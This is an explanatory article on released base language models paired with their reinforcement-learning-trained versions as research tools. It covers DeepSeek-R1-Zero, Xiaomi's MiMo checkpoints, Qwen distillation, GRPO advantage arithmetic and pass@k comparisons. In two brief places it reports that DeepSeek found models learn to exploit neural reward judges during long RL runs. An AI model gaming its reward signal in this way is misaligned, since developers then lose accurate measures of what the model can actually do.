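# Released Base Models and Their RL-Trained Versions as Research Infrastructure

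## What a base model and its RL-trained version can show

Some AI developers publish a language model at two points in its training. The earlier version, the base model, has learned to predict text. The developer produces the later version by training the base model further with reinforcement learning (RL). In RL, the model answers questions, and the developer scores the answers and adjusts the model's weights (its numerical parameters) to make high-scoring answers more likely. The two versions form a base-RL pair. The best-known pair is DeepSeek-V3-Base and DeepSeek-R1-Zero, whose weights the Chinese company DeepSeek made public.

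Researchers outside the company can ask both models the same questions and measure what changed. They can also run RL on the base model themselves. How much they learn depends on what kinds of training came between the two versions and on what the base model had already absorbed.

### From raw text to reinforcement learning

Pretraining takes a neural network with random weights and trains it on trillions of tokens (words or pieces of words) to predict each one from those before it. The resulting model can continue a document, but the procedure doesn't distinguish continuations people would want from ones they wouldn't (Wang, Ramnath and colleagues, 2024, in their survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training*).

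Many developers follow pretraining with mid-training, a shorter stage on selected data. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes a model family from the Allen Institute for AI that was pretrained on up to 5.9 trillion tokens, then mid-trained on 100 billion tokens of mathematics, code and question answering, then trained on another 50 or 100 billion tokens that include long documents. The developers included instructions and worked reasoning in the mid-training data to prepare the model for later training. "Base model" usually refers to the weights after all these stages, so a base model may have seen plenty of step-by-step reasoning before RL begins.

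Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) comes next in most recipes. The developer collects prompts with example responses and trains the model to imitate the responses. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the model on pairs of responses to the same prompt, one preferred and one rejected, to make the preferred one more likely relative to the other. The pairs come from a fixed collection, and the model generates no new responses during training.

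In RL, the model writes new answers, which must then be scored. In the older approach, a second neural network trained on human preferences scores them. *Tulu 3* (2024) introduced the name reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) for a variant that replaces this network with a program. The program checks, for example, whether a mathematical answer is right or whether a response obeys a stated constraint.

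Wang and colleagues show that one formula covers these stages. Each update moves the weights in the direction

average over tokens of: coefficient × gradient of log-probability(token)

In pretraining and SFT the coefficient is always 1, so the update makes every token of the training text more likely, good or bad. In RL the model writes the text itself, and the coefficient depends on the reward and can be negative, which makes an answer less likely.

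Developers usually run the stages in a chain. *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (2026) describes one for a small model, OLMo 2 1B: SFT starts from the end of mid-training, DPO from the final SFT model, a first round of RLVR from the final DPO model, and a second round from the end of the first. RL therefore starts two stages past the base, so the difference between the base's scores and the final model's includes the effects of SFT and DPO as well as RL. Zero RL avoids this problem by applying RL directly to a base model. R1-Zero is the standard example.

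### How DeepSeek trained R1-Zero

*DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025) describes the run, and the peer-reviewed version, *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025), gives the same settings and scores. The base model, DeepSeek-V3-Base, has 671 billion parameters, 37 billion of them active for each token, and was pretrained on 14.8 trillion tokens.

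Each training step used 32 questions with checkable answers. DeepSeek put each question into a fixed template that describes a conversation in which an assistant thinks a problem through and then answers. The template specifies one pair of tags for the reasoning and another for the answer, and it ends where the assistant's reply should begin. A base model continues text, so it writes the reply. DeepSeek specified only the layout and gave no advice on how to reason, because it wanted to observe what RL alone would produce.

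The model then wrote 16 answers to each question, sampled with enough randomness that they differed. A program gave each answer an accuracy reward and a format reward, weighted equally. For mathematics, the accuracy reward was 1 if the final answer matched the reference and 0 otherwise. For programming problems, the checker ran the code against test cases. The format reward went to answers that kept their reasoning inside the prescribed tags. DeepSeek did not use a neural network as a judge because it had found that models learn to exploit such judges in long RL runs.

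To turn rewards into updates DeepSeek used group relative policy optimization (GRPO), an algorithm that *DeepSeekMath* (2024) proposed. GRPO scores each answer against the others for the same question. If r₁ to r₁₆ are the rewards of the sixteen answers, the advantage of answer i is

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean(r₁, …, r₁₆)) / std(r₁, …, r₁₆)

where std is the standard deviation. Proximal policy optimization (PPO), the older algorithm, estimates how good an answer is with the help of a value model, a further network usually about as large as the one in training. GRPO lets the group average do that job. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) points to the saving, one fewer set of weights in memory, and adds that GRPO runs often sample far more answers per prompt, since the advantage has meaning only relative to the rest of the group.

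The weight update raises the probability of answers with a positive advantage and lowers it for those with a negative one. In full, the algorithm maximizes the average over the group of

min(ρᵢAᵢ, clip(ρᵢ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε)Aᵢ) − β · KL

Here ρᵢ is the probability of answer i under the weights now in training, divided by its probability under the weights that produced it. The clip removes the incentive to push this ratio beyond a set range. KL measures how far the model has moved from a reference copy, and β, which DeepSeek set at 0.001, is the weight of the penalty for moving. DeepSeek replaced the reference copy with the latest model every 400 steps. For most of the run, the penalty therefore applied to R1-Zero's distance from a recent version of itself rather than from DeepSeek-V3-Base, so the final model could end up far from DeepSeek-V3-Base.

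The run lasted 10,400 steps, or about 5.3 million sampled answers. It is less clear which questions the model practised on. At 32 questions a step and a stated 1.6 passes over the data, the run should have used about 208,000 distinct questions, but DeepSeek-AI lists fewer than 90,000 reasoning questions. That list may describe the data for DeepSeek-R1, the later product model, rather than for R1-Zero. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (Marjanović, Patel and colleagues, 2025) describes the sources of R1-Zero's training data as unknown.

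### One group of answers in numbers

In an invented example from early in training, three of the sixteen answers to one question are correct and use the tags, nine are wrong but use the tags, and four are wrong and don't use them. Each reward is either 1 or 0.

| Kind of answer (invented) | Number | Accuracy | Format | Total reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, tags in place | 3 | 1 | 1 | 2 | +1.61 |
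| Wrong, tags in place | 9 | 0 | 1 | 1 | +0.09 |
| Wrong, tags missing | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −1.42 |

The mean reward is 15/16, or about 0.94, and the standard deviation is about 0.66. A correct answer therefore gets an advantage of (2 − 0.94)/0.66 = 1.61. Wrong answers with tags are also slightly reinforced, because their formatting reward alone puts them just above the group average.

Later in training, nearly all answers use the tags. If all sixteen do and three are still correct, the format reward adds 1 to every score, so it no longer affects how the answers compare. The correct answers now get +2.08 and the wrong ones get −0.48.

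Rare correct answers get the largest advantages. If one answer in sixteen is correct and all sixteen use the tags, the correct answer's advantage is +3.87. If none is correct, every reward equals the mean and the model learns nothing about how to solve the question. GRPO can only strengthen answers that the model already produces occasionally, so much of the argument about these models concerns pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of k sampled answers is correct.

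### What one pair measures

DeepSeek's headline result is R1-Zero's improvement on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a competition for high-school students. In the current version of the paper, accuracy rose from 15.6% at the start of RL to 77.9%. The final figure is the average accuracy over 64 sampled answers per problem. Taking the most common answer among several samples raised accuracy to 86.7%.

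Let M stand for any measure of behaviour: accuracy on a test, average length of an answer, or how often the model writes "wait". The effect of training on M is

M(RL model) − M(base)

which for R1-Zero on AIME 2024 is 77.9 − 15.6, or 62.3 percentage points. In medicine a before-and-after comparison like this would be weak evidence, because patients change on their own while the treatment runs. A saved base model does not change. It shows how the model would have behaved without the extra training, provided the researcher gives both models the same prompts and samples from them in the same way.

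The difference between the two checkpoints reflects everything the developer did between them. At step 8,200 of R1-Zero's run, DeepSeek raised the maximum answer length from 32,768 to 65,536 tokens, and both accuracy and answer length jumped. The 62.3 points include the effects of that change and of the choice of questions, rewards and template. For many other pairs, the developer did much more between the checkpoints. DeepSeek-R1 descends from the same base as R1-Zero, but according to Marjanović and colleagues, its final version went through SFT on about 800,000 examples, many generated by a model that had already been through RL, and then another round of RL. On IF-Eval, which tests whether a model follows instructions about form, R1 scores 83.3 and R1-Zero 46.6. A study that used R1 instead of R1-Zero as the RL-trained model would attribute that whole gap to RL.

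Subtracting the base model's score from the RL-trained model's score also doesn't correct for every fault in the test. DeepSeek deleted pretraining text that shared a ten-word sequence with an evaluation question or its solution, but it acknowledges that such a filter misses paraphrases, and AIME 2024 took place before the base model's knowledge cutoff of July 2024. If the pretraining data included some of the problems, subtraction cancels only the part of the resulting advantage that is equal in both scores.

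The result also comes from only one base. DeepSeek-AI suggests that pretraining mattered because the data contained a lot of mathematics, code and written-out reasoning, which allowed the base to produce plausible solutions for RL to select from. That may well be right, but comparing R1-Zero with its base cannot test it, because the test requires a second base with different pretraining.

### Two bases, and the interaction of pretraining with RL

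Suppose a researcher gives two bases, A and B, the same RL: the same questions, rewards, template, settings and number of steps. Each base then has its own gain. The interaction of pretraining with RL is the difference between the gains:

[M(RL model A) − M(base A)] − [M(RL model B) − M(base B)]

Four invented accuracies show how it works.

| Invented scores (%) | Before RL | After RL | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
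| Base A | 30 | 60 | 30 |
| Base B | 10 | 25 | 15 |

The same RL raised A's score by 30 points and B's by 15, an interaction of 15 points. The final scores alone would overstate this difference, because 20 of the 35 points separating the finished models existed before RL began.

Which base model responds more strongly to RL can also depend on the scale used. RL doubled A's score and multiplied B's by 2.5, so B responded more strongly when measured by ratios. *Causal inference and effect estimation using observational data* explains that the presence and size of an interaction depend on whether one compares differences or ratios. A claim that one base "responds better to RL" therefore needs to specify the scale. It also needs more data than a claim about a single gain, because errors in all four scores affect the result. If each score has an independent standard error of 2 points, the interaction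 has a standard error of 4 points, and differences between runs of the same RL recipe may add to the uncertainty.

Part of any interaction between base model and RL recipe comes directly from how GRPO calculates advantages. If base A solves a question once in sixteen tries and base B never solves it, A's one success receives an advantage of +3.87, while B receives no push towards a solution. The same recipe therefore gives the two models different training signals. The experiment is still valid, because this difference is one of the ways pretraining shapes what RL can do.

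It is harder to show which feature of pretraining caused the 15 points. Researchers face a similar problem in life-course epidemiology, which studies how early conditions alter the effects of later ones. *Incorporating concepts and methods from causal inference into life course epidemiology* gives the example that improving adult nutrition may affect diabetes differently in people who ate badly as children than in people who ate well. The commentary calls this effect modification. It reserves "interaction" for a stronger claim, that the effect of adult nutrition would change if someone could set childhood nutrition to one level or the other. Effect modification and interaction can differ because people who ate badly as children tend to differ from others in many other ways. *Methods in causal inference. Part 2* gives a simpler example of effect modification. Researchers can ask whether attending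 religious services affects people born in Australia and people born in Egypt differently without imagining any change to where they were born.

A researcher who chooses between base A and base B sets the base as a whole package, so the 15-point difference is a true interaction between RL and the choice of base. For any single ingredient of the package, it is only effect modification. If A's mid-training included worked solutions to mathematics problems and B's did not, but A is also larger and saw more code, any of the three, or some mixture of them, could explain the difference. To attribute it to the worked solutions, someone has to train two bases that differ only in that respect, then give both the same RL. For most released bases, outsiders can't even list the differences. Ettinger and colleagues observe that the leading open work on RLVR builds on models whose developers have not disclosed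 their pretraining or mid-training data.

### Why outsiders depend on releases

DeepSeek-AI reports that R1-Zero's RL run used 512 H800 graphics processors for about 198 hours, which it prices at $202,000. Pretraining costs far more. Ettinger and colleagues quote $5.576 million for DeepSeek-V3. Their own 32-billion-parameter reasoning model took 56 days on 1,024 H100 processors from the start of pretraining to the final evaluation, which they price at $2.75 million. That figure leaves out much of the research behind the model, because it mostly covers applying a recipe already developed on smaller models.

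A group that starts from a released base of DeepSeek's size avoids more than nine-tenths of the training cost, but it has to accept the developer's pretraining choices. A controlled experiment, with two pretraining runs that differ in one feature and an RL run on each, would cost about $11.6 million at DeepSeek's prices. Few university groups can spend that on a single comparison, or even $202,000 on a single RL run. The rest work with what developers release, or run the experiment on much smaller models and hope that the result carries over.

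## Which pairs have been released, and what lies between the two models

In most available base-RL pairs, the developer used other steps besides RL to turn the base model into the second model. In several, the last step was distillation, which trains one model on the outputs or token probabilities of another.

DeepSeek released R1-Zero and R1 in January 2025. The phone maker Xiaomi followed with four versions of a small model, described in *MiMo* (LLM-Core Xiaomi, 2025). Alibaba's Qwen team publishes the bases that outside researchers use most, and the *Qwen3 Technical Report* (Qwen Team, 2025) explains how the team turned one generation of them into finished models. *Open-Reasoner-Zero* (2025) describes another group's RL on Qwen2.5 bases. Two newer reports cover much larger models: *DeepSeek-V4* (DeepSeek-AI, 2026) and *Ring-Zero* (Tang, Cao et al., 2026), in which a group at Renmin University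 and Ant Group describes zero RL on a model with a trillion parameters.

| Developer | Base | Later model | Date | Steps between them | RL data, code or intermediate checkpoints |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | DeepSeek-V3-Base | R1-Zero | Jan 2025 | RL | RL prompts described by type and number |
| DeepSeek | DeepSeek-V3-Base | R1 | Jan 2025 | SFT, RL, SFT, RL | As above; three intermediate checkpoints named, apparently not released |
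| Xiaomi | MiMo-7B-Base | MiMo-7B-RL-Zero | May 2025 | RL | RL problems described |
| Xiaomi | MiMo-7B-Base | MiMo-7B-RL | May 2025 | SFT, RL | SFT checkpoint released |
| Qwen | Qwen2.5 and Qwen2.5-Math bases | Qwen's Instruct versions | Sept 2024 | SFT, then RL | No RL data |
| Open-Reasoner-Zero | Qwen2.5 bases | Open-Reasoner-Zero, 7B, 32B and other sizes | Mar 2025 | RL | RL data, code and settings released |
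| Qwen | Qwen3 bases, 0.6B to 14B and 30B-A3B | Qwen3, same sizes | May 2025 | Distillation from larger Qwen3 models | Method described |
| Qwen | Qwen3-32B and 235B-A22B bases, apparently not public | Qwen3, same sizes | May 2025 | SFT, RL, SFT, RL | RL problems described |
| Qwen | Qwen3.5 bases, including 9B and 35B-A3B | Qwen3.5 | Feb 2026 | Not itemized on the base cards | None listed on the base cards |
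| DeepSeek | DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base and V4-Pro-Base | DeepSeek-V4-Flash and V4-Pro | 2026 | SFT and RL for separate specialists, then distillation into one model | Method described |
| Ant Group and Renmin University | Ling-2.5-1T-Base | Ring-2.5-1T-Zero | July 2026 | RL, SFT on the model's own answers, RL, RL | Unclear whether even the weights are public |
| OpenAI | None | gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b | Aug 2025 | Unknown | None |

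In the Qwen names, "A3B" means that the model uses 3 billion of its parameters for each token.

### One DeepSeek base with two descendants

R1-Zero differs from DeepSeek-V3-Base by a single RL run, which makes it the cleanest pair at that scale. DeepSeek built R1 from the same base because R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese. *DeepSeek-R1* lays out four steps:

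1. SFT on a few thousand "cold-start" examples of reasoning in a conversational style.
2. RL with an extra reward for language consistency, equal to the share of words in the reasoning that belong to the target language.
3. The large SFT round of about 800,000 examples. Roughly three-quarters are correct reasoning answers, and the rest cover tasks such as writing, translation and factual questions.
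4. A further 1,700 steps of RL. DeepSeek added rewards from models trained on preferences only in the last 400 steps, because it had found that longer exposure led the model to exploit them.

R1 and R1-Zero were both trained from V3-Base, but some of R1's cold-start examples came from R1-Zero. DeepSeek sampled answers from R1-Zero and kept the ones that were correct and readable. Human annotators rewrote the reasoning in a more natural style, a language model rewrote more of it using their versions as examples, and people checked the results.

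Guo and colleagues report that R1-Zero tends to write "we" or avoid the first person when it solves a problem, while R1 writes "I" more often. They chose the first-person style for R1 because users find it more engaging, and they warn that R1's vivid reasoning mostly reflects heuristics that DeepSeek engineered. A researcher who counted pronouns in V3-Base and R1 might conclude that RL had made the model more self-referential, even though annotators had written much of that change into the training data.

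DeepSeek calls the intermediate checkpoints Dev1, Dev2 and Dev3. Outsiders could measure the effect of each step separately if they had the weights, but DeepSeek doesn't appear to have released them. Comparing V3-Base with R1 shows only the combined effect of all four steps.

### Xiaomi's four checkpoints

Xiaomi released four models: MiMo-7B-Base, an SFT version of it, a model trained with RL from the base (RL-Zero), and a model trained with RL from the SFT version (RL). Each RL run therefore has a public starting checkpoint (the exact weights from which the run began). *MiMo* reports scores for all four models, and the last two columns here show the differences between scores.

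| Test (accuracy, %) | Base | RL-Zero | SFT | RL | Gain from RL on base | Gain from RL on SFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 32.9 | 56.4 | 58.7 | 68.2 | 23.5 | 9.5 |
| AIME 2025 | 24.3 | 46.3 | 44.3 | 55.4 | 22.0 | 11.1 |
| LiveCodeBench v5 | 32.9 | 49.1 | 52.3 | 57.8 | 16.2 | 5.5 |
| LiveCodeBench v6 | 29.1 | 42.9 | 45.5 | 49.3 | 13.8 | 3.8 |
| MATH500 | 37.4 | 93.6 | 93.0 | 95.8 | 56.2 | 2.8 |

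On AIME 2024, the final RL model scores 35.3 points above the base, with 25.8 of those points coming from SFT and 9.5 from RL. Comparing only the base and final models would not show this split.

RL adds more points when it starts from the base, but the model that went through SFT first ends up with higher scores on every test. The two gains are hard to compare because the SFT model had less room to improve and had already learned from about 500,000 example responses, some of them distilled from other models. Xiaomi also used an SFT version of MiMo to filter the mathematics problems for RL, removing about half of them because that version solved them more than 90% of the time. The remaining problems may have been too hard for the base to learn from efficiently.

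The MATH500 row needs more caution. Xiaomi reports that the base scores 37.4 on MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems, and also 37.4 on the MATH benchmark with four worked examples in the prompt. The base's MATH500 score probably comes from the second test. If so, the 56-point gain reflects a change of problems and prompt as well as the effect of RL. Because the weights are public, anyone can avoid this problem by rerunning the base under the same conditions as the other three models.

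### Qwen: good bases, awkward pairs

Qwen released the Qwen2.5 bases and the more specialized Qwen2.5-Math bases in September 2024. Its Instruct versions went through SFT before RL, so, as with R1, comparing them with their bases doesn't isolate the effect of RL. Researchers who want to measure that effect usually take a Qwen base and run RL on it themselves.

*Open-Reasoner-Zero* ran PPO directly on Qwen base models, with simple rule-based rewards and no KL penalty, and released the code, settings, training data and weights in several sizes. The 32B version starts from the same base as DeepSeek-R1-Zero-Qwen-32B, DeepSeek's own attempt at zero RL on a Qwen model, so the two training recipes can be compared on the same base. Outsiders know more about the RL in this pair than about R1-Zero's, but they know little about the pretraining because Qwen has not released the data, which may have included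 test problems.

Qwen3 models range from 0.6 billion to 235 billion parameters, and the *Qwen3 Technical Report* lists six sizes that Qwen trained by distillation: 0.6B, 1.7B, 4B, 8B, 14B and 30B-A3B. A university group could easily run Qwen3-8B-Base next to Qwen3-8B, but the difference between them would reflect distillation, not RL on the 8B base.

Qwen distilled the small models in two phases. It first trained each one to imitate answers from larger models, both with and without long reasoning. The small model then generated its own answers, and Qwen trained it to bring its token probabilities closer to those of Qwen3-32B or Qwen3-235B-A22B. Qwen found that distillation worked better than putting a small model through the full pipeline and took a tenth of the GPU hours. The small models therefore acquired the results of RL on a different, larger base model.

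Only the 32B and 235B-A22B sizes went through RL themselves. Qwen began with SFT on reasoning answers selected from candidates generated by QwQ-32B, an earlier reasoning model, then ran RL on 3,995 problems with checkable answers. A second round of SFT taught the models to answer with or without visible reasoning, and a final round of RL covered more than 20 kinds of task. During the first RL round, the 235B model's score on AIME 2024 rose from 70.1% to 85.1% in 170 steps. That 15-point gain came during RL, but the round started from a checkpoint already trained on QwQ-32B's answers.

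Qwen describes all Qwen3 models as publicly accessible, but the bases of these two sizes do not appear to be public. Releasing them would help less than one might expect, because two rounds of SFT also separate each base from its finished model. The checkpoint just before the first RL round would be more useful.

Qwen has published Qwen3.5 base models, including 35B-A3B and 9B. In the model cards, Qwen advertises large-scale RL across the family but doesn't list the training stages of each finished model. Given how Qwen trained the small Qwen3 models, it would be unwise to assume that a small Qwen3.5 model was trained with RL on its own base.

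### DeepSeek-V4 and the merging of specialists

DeepSeek uses distillation in its largest models too. DeepSeek-V4-Pro has 1.6 trillion parameters and DeepSeek-V4-Flash has 284 billion. DeepSeek trained a separate specialist, with SFT and then GRPO, for each of several domains, including mathematics, coding, tool use and instruction following. It then used on-policy distillation to train one model to match the specialists. *DeepSeek-V4* describes this step as a complete replacement for the previous generation's single RL stage, which mixed the domains.

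In on-policy distillation the student writes an answer, and the training procedure compares its probabilities with a teacher's at each token. DeepSeek minimizes the reverse KL divergence, which for one position in the text is

sum over tokens v of: student(v) × log[student(v) / teacher(v)]

Suppose only two continuations are possible, a correct step and a mistake. The teacher gives them probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, and the student gives them 0.2 and 0.8. The divergence is 0.2 × log(0.2/0.9) + 0.8 × log(0.8/0.1), or about 1.36, and training lowers it by moving the student's probability towards the correct step. The student gets this correction even if every complete answer it writes is wrong, whereas GRPO then gives no signal about how to solve the problem.

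Comparing V4 with its base is therefore a poor test of RL. If V4 solves a problem that its base never solves in thousands of attempts, a specialist may have learned the solution during SFT and passed it on to V4. Even answer length is hard to interpret, because DeepSeek trained specialists with different length penalties to give V4 three levels of reasoning effort. Outsiders would need the weights of one specialist from immediately before and after its GRPO run to isolate the effect of RL.

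The trillion-parameter Ring-2.5-1T-Zero was trained with SFT as well as RL, although its name suggests RL alone. Tang and colleagues first ran RL directly on Ling-2.5-1T-Base. The answers grew long and repetitive, and small numerical differences between the software that generated answers and the software that updated the weights threatened to destabilize training. The researchers therefore collected the first RL model's shortest correct answers, trimmed them and used them for SFT on the original base. They then ran two more rounds of RL.

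On AIME 2026, the model scored 84.2% after the first RL stage, 88.1% after the SFT step and 92.5% after the second RL stage. Only the first-stage model differs from its base by RL alone. The SFT step started again from the base, so the first RL stage influenced the final model's weights only through the text it had produced for SFT.

Tang and colleagues also trained a 104-billion-parameter version, which scored 65.3% on the same test after its first RL stage. They conclude that larger models benefit disproportionately from zero RL. But their main results don't include scores for the two base models, so it's unclear how much, if any, of the 18.9-point difference existed before RL began.

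### gpt-oss has no public base

OpenAI's gpt-oss is open-weight and trained with RL, but it can't serve as half of a base-RL pair because the release consists of two finished models and no base model. *LLMs4All* (2025), a review of language models, reports that they were trained with RL and methods drawn from OpenAI's internal systems, and that they use a fixed chat format with separate channels for reasoning, tool calls and final answers.

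Outsiders can still study how the finished models behave. The *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that gpt-oss-120b scores 56.3% on AIME 2024 at low reasoning effort and 95.8% at high effort, without tools. That comparison measures the effect of a setting in one trained model, but it can't show how well the model did before RL. Nobody outside OpenAI can rerun the RL from the starting checkpoint.

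### What a base model has already seen

Base models are less raw than the name suggests. Developers use "base" for the last checkpoint before a separate post-training phase, and they differ in how much question answering, worked reasoning and chat formatting they include in the training data before that point.

DeepSeek claims the plainest pretraining data. Guo and colleagues write that V3-Base was trained only on ordinary web pages and e-books, with no synthetic data (text that a developer generates with a model for use in training). They concede that some of the web pages contained many answers written by OpenAI models, so the base model may have learned from them indirectly. They add that DeepSeek did not intentionally include OpenAI-generated text in the final phase of pretraining.

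The concession makes it harder to tell where R1-Zero's habits came from. If a habit such as checking its own work shows up during RL, it might have come from human writing, from the reward, or from another company's post-trained model by way of the web. If DeepSeek's statement is true, it didn't deliberately copy other models' output, but without the training data, outsiders can't measure how much model-written text the base absorbed. V4's bases differ from V3-Base because DeepSeek filtered out web text that looked mass-produced by machines and added agentic data (multi-step tasks that use tools) during mid-training.

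Qwen deliberately trained Qwen3 on a large amount of synthetic text. Earlier Qwen models generated trillions of the roughly 36 trillion training tokens, as textbooks, questions with answers, instructions and code. Qwen obtained trillions more by using one model to extract text from PDF documents and another to clean it up. A later pretraining stage of about 5 trillion tokens raised the share of reasoning and synthetic text.

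Pretraining and SFT use the same kind of update, so a Qwen3 base has already had something close to instruction tuning, mixed into a much larger body of text. "Zero RL" on such a base means only that the researcher added no SFT stage, not that the model had no earlier training in answering questions.

In the last of MiMo-7B-Base's three pretraining stages, Xiaomi used synthetic answers to mathematics, programming and creative-writing prompts for about 10% of the training mixture. It used reasoning models to generate such data. The stage ran for about 2 trillion tokens, so the answers may amount to about 200 billion tokens. Before any RL, MiMo-7B-Base scores 32.9% on AIME 2024, compared with 10.1% for Qwen2.5-7B and 0.3% for Meta's base model Llama-3.1-8B. On MMLU, a test of general knowledge, it scores 71.2%, compared with 74.2% for Qwen2.5-7B.

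The advantage on AIME therefore does not show that the model is generally stronger. The synthetic answers are a likely cause, although Xiaomi had also raised the share of mathematics and code to about 70% of the training data in the previous stage. Either way, MiMo-7B-RL-Zero is clean only in the sense that nothing but RL separates it from its base, which had already been trained to imitate models that were good at reasoning.

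Chat formatting also blurs the line, though to a lesser extent. Chat models use control tokens to mark the start and end of each speaker's turn. One would not expect a pure text predictor to have learned these tokens. Qwen describes the weights as "pre-trained only" on both of its Qwen3.5 base model cards, but notes that it trained the tokens.

The control tokens were trained in advance so that users who adapt the model with LoRA don't also have to update the embeddings, the table that holds one list of numbers for every token. LoRA, which many users rely on, trains small additional matrices and leaves most of the original weights unchanged. In the 9B model, the embedding table has 248,320 rows of 4,096 numbers, or about a billion parameters.

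The cards don't describe the text Qwen used to train the tokens, which may have appeared in full conversations or in something much more limited. The 9B base card lists the training stage as "Pre-training & Post-training" but also calls the model pre-trained only. The first description may have been left over from the finished model's card, since the 35B-A3B base card lists only "Pre-training".

A base model's familiarity with the chat format affects how much it appears to gain from RL. An ordinary base model can fail a test because it doesn't end its answer properly or continues into a made-up next question. RL soon corrects this, and the score jumps without any improvement in mathematics. The jump will be smaller for a base model that can already follow the chat format. Two base models with equal mathematical ability could therefore show quite different "effects of RL", so researchers should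 test each one with several prompts before subtracting its score from that of the RL-trained version.

### Choosing a pair for a question

V3-Base and R1-Zero remain the best choice for studying the effect of RL alone on a very large model. Researchers can use MiMo-7B-Base and MiMo-7B-RL-Zero to check whether a finding holds for another developer's model, and both are small enough for a university group to run. But the two pairs differ in size, pretraining and RL recipe, so if their results disagree, researchers couldn't tell from that alone which difference was responsible.

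MiMo is the best of these releases for separating SFT from RL, because all four checkpoints are public. R1 is useful for studying what an entire post-training pipeline did to a base, which matters to people who care about the models the public uses. Researchers can also use the V4 models or finished Qwen models for this, provided they don't report the result as an effect of RL. The small Qwen3 pairs suit research on distillation, and their bases make good starting points for new RL runs.

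Open-Reasoner-Zero is the best starting point for experiments that change the RL. It is the only entry in the table released with its RL data, code and settings, so a researcher can change the reward or the choice of problems and keep the rest the same. R1-Zero's base is also public, but rerunning its RL costs far more, and the exact questions used in that training are unknown.

Researchers cannot use any of these pairs to establish which aspect of pretraining made RL work. They would need models such as Olmo 3 RL-Zero, for which the Allen Institute released the pretraining data along with the weights.

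## Comparing how many problems the two models solve

The simplest way to compare a base model with its RL-trained version is to give both the same problems and count how many each solves. With one attempt per problem, the RL-trained model usually solves more. With hundreds of attempts, the base model often catches up and sometimes overtakes it. Since 2025, researchers have disagreed about whether this means that RL adds no new ability and only makes a model better at finding solutions the base model could already produce.

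### Pass@k and its estimator

Pass@k counts a problem as solved if any of k answers is correct, so pass@1 is ordinary accuracy. If a model solves a problem with probability p on each attempt, all k attempts fail with probability (1 − p)^k, so

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

In practice p is unknown. A researcher could sample exactly k answers and check whether any is right, but that gives only a yes or a no for each problem. The usual method is to sample n answers, where n is at least k, count the c correct ones, and compute

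1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k answers from the n, and C(n − c, k) is the number of those sets that contain no correct answer. The formula gives the fraction of sets with at least one correct answer. Each set is a fair sample of k attempts, so the estimate is right on average. The score for the test is the average of this estimate over all the problems.

Suppose 3 of 16 answers are correct and k is 4. There are 1,820 possible sets of four answers, of which 715 contain only wrong answers, so the estimate is 61%. Using 3/16 for p in the first formula instead gives 56%. This shortcut gives estimates that are too low on average, because (1 − p)^k is a convex function of p.

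When k equals n, the only possible set of k attempts is the full set, so the estimate for each problem is again either 0 or 1. The right-hand end of a pass@k curve is often at k = n. AIME 2024 has 30 problems, so a single correct answer among a thousand attempts at a problem can raise the score at that end by 3.3 percentage points.

### How a more accurate model falls behind

For example, a base model might solve each of two test problems 10% of the time. After RL, it might solve one 90% of the time and never solve the other.

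| Attempts per problem (k) | Base | RL model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 45% |
| 4 | 34% | 50% |
| 7 | 52% | 50% |
| 16 | 81% | 50% |
| 64 | about 100% | 50% |

The base model overtakes the RL model at seven attempts per problem. The RL model is still the better choice for a single attempt, where it is more than four times as accurate. But it can no longer solve one problem that the base model could, and pass@1 does not show this loss.

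GRPO could produce this result even if the two problems were equally hard. At a 10% solve rate, a group of 8 answers has a 43% chance of containing no correct one, in which case the problem gives no learning signal while updates from other problems keep changing the model's weights. If a problem happens to get a few correct answers early, training reinforces them and the model solves it more often. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) explains lost problems in a similar way, arguing that training with few samples can concentrate probability on a wrong answer even when the base model gave the right one some probability.

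### The crossover in released models

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) started the dispute with *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*. They mostly tested RL-trained models that other groups had released.

| Subject | Starting checkpoint | RL-trained model | Tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | Qwen2.5 bases (7B, 14B, 32B) and Llama-3.1-8B | Zero-RL models from the SimpleRL-Zoo project | GSM8K, MATH500, Minerva, OlympiadBench, AIME 2024, AMC 2023 |
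| Mathematics | Qwen2.5-Math-7B and Qwen2.5-32B | Oat-Zero-7B and DAPO-32B | AIME 2024 |
| Programming | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct-1M | Code-R1 | LiveCodeBench, HumanEval+, MBPP+ |
| Programming | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | DeepCoder-14B | LiveCodeBench |
| Problems with images | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | The same model after RL on geometry | MathVista, MathVision |

Only the mathematics models were trained with RL directly from a base model (zero RL). The programming and image models started from checkpoints that had already had some post-training, because open projects had found zero RL unstable in those domains.

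Yue and colleagues gave both models in each pair the same prompt, without worked examples, and allowed up to 16,384 tokens per answer (32,000 for the programming models). They took k up to 128 on the larger mathematics tests and up to 1,024 on AIME and AMC. The RL models led at k = 1, with Oat-Zero and DAPO ahead by nearly 30 points. The base models' scores rose faster as k increased and overtook the RL models' scores when k reached the tens or hundreds. On Minerva, a set of science and mathematics questions, the 32B base model was about 9 points ahead at k = 128. The programming and image tests showed the same pattern.

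On AIME 2024, Qwen2.5-7B solved 23 of the 30 problems at least once. Its RL-trained version solved 19, all of which the base model also solved. In a sample of LiveCodeBench problems, the RL-trained model solved 20, including one that its starting checkpoint missed.

To see whether the base could have written the RL model's solutions, the researchers measured perplexity. For a response of T tokens this is

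exp(−(1/T) × sum over tokens of log P(token | problem, earlier tokens))

and a low value means that a model finds the response likely. Under the base, the RL model's solutions had perplexities in the lower part of the range for the base's own answers. The base was therefore quite likely to write text of that kind. This test covered only two problems, which is thin support for the claim that every reasoning path in the RL model already exists in the base.

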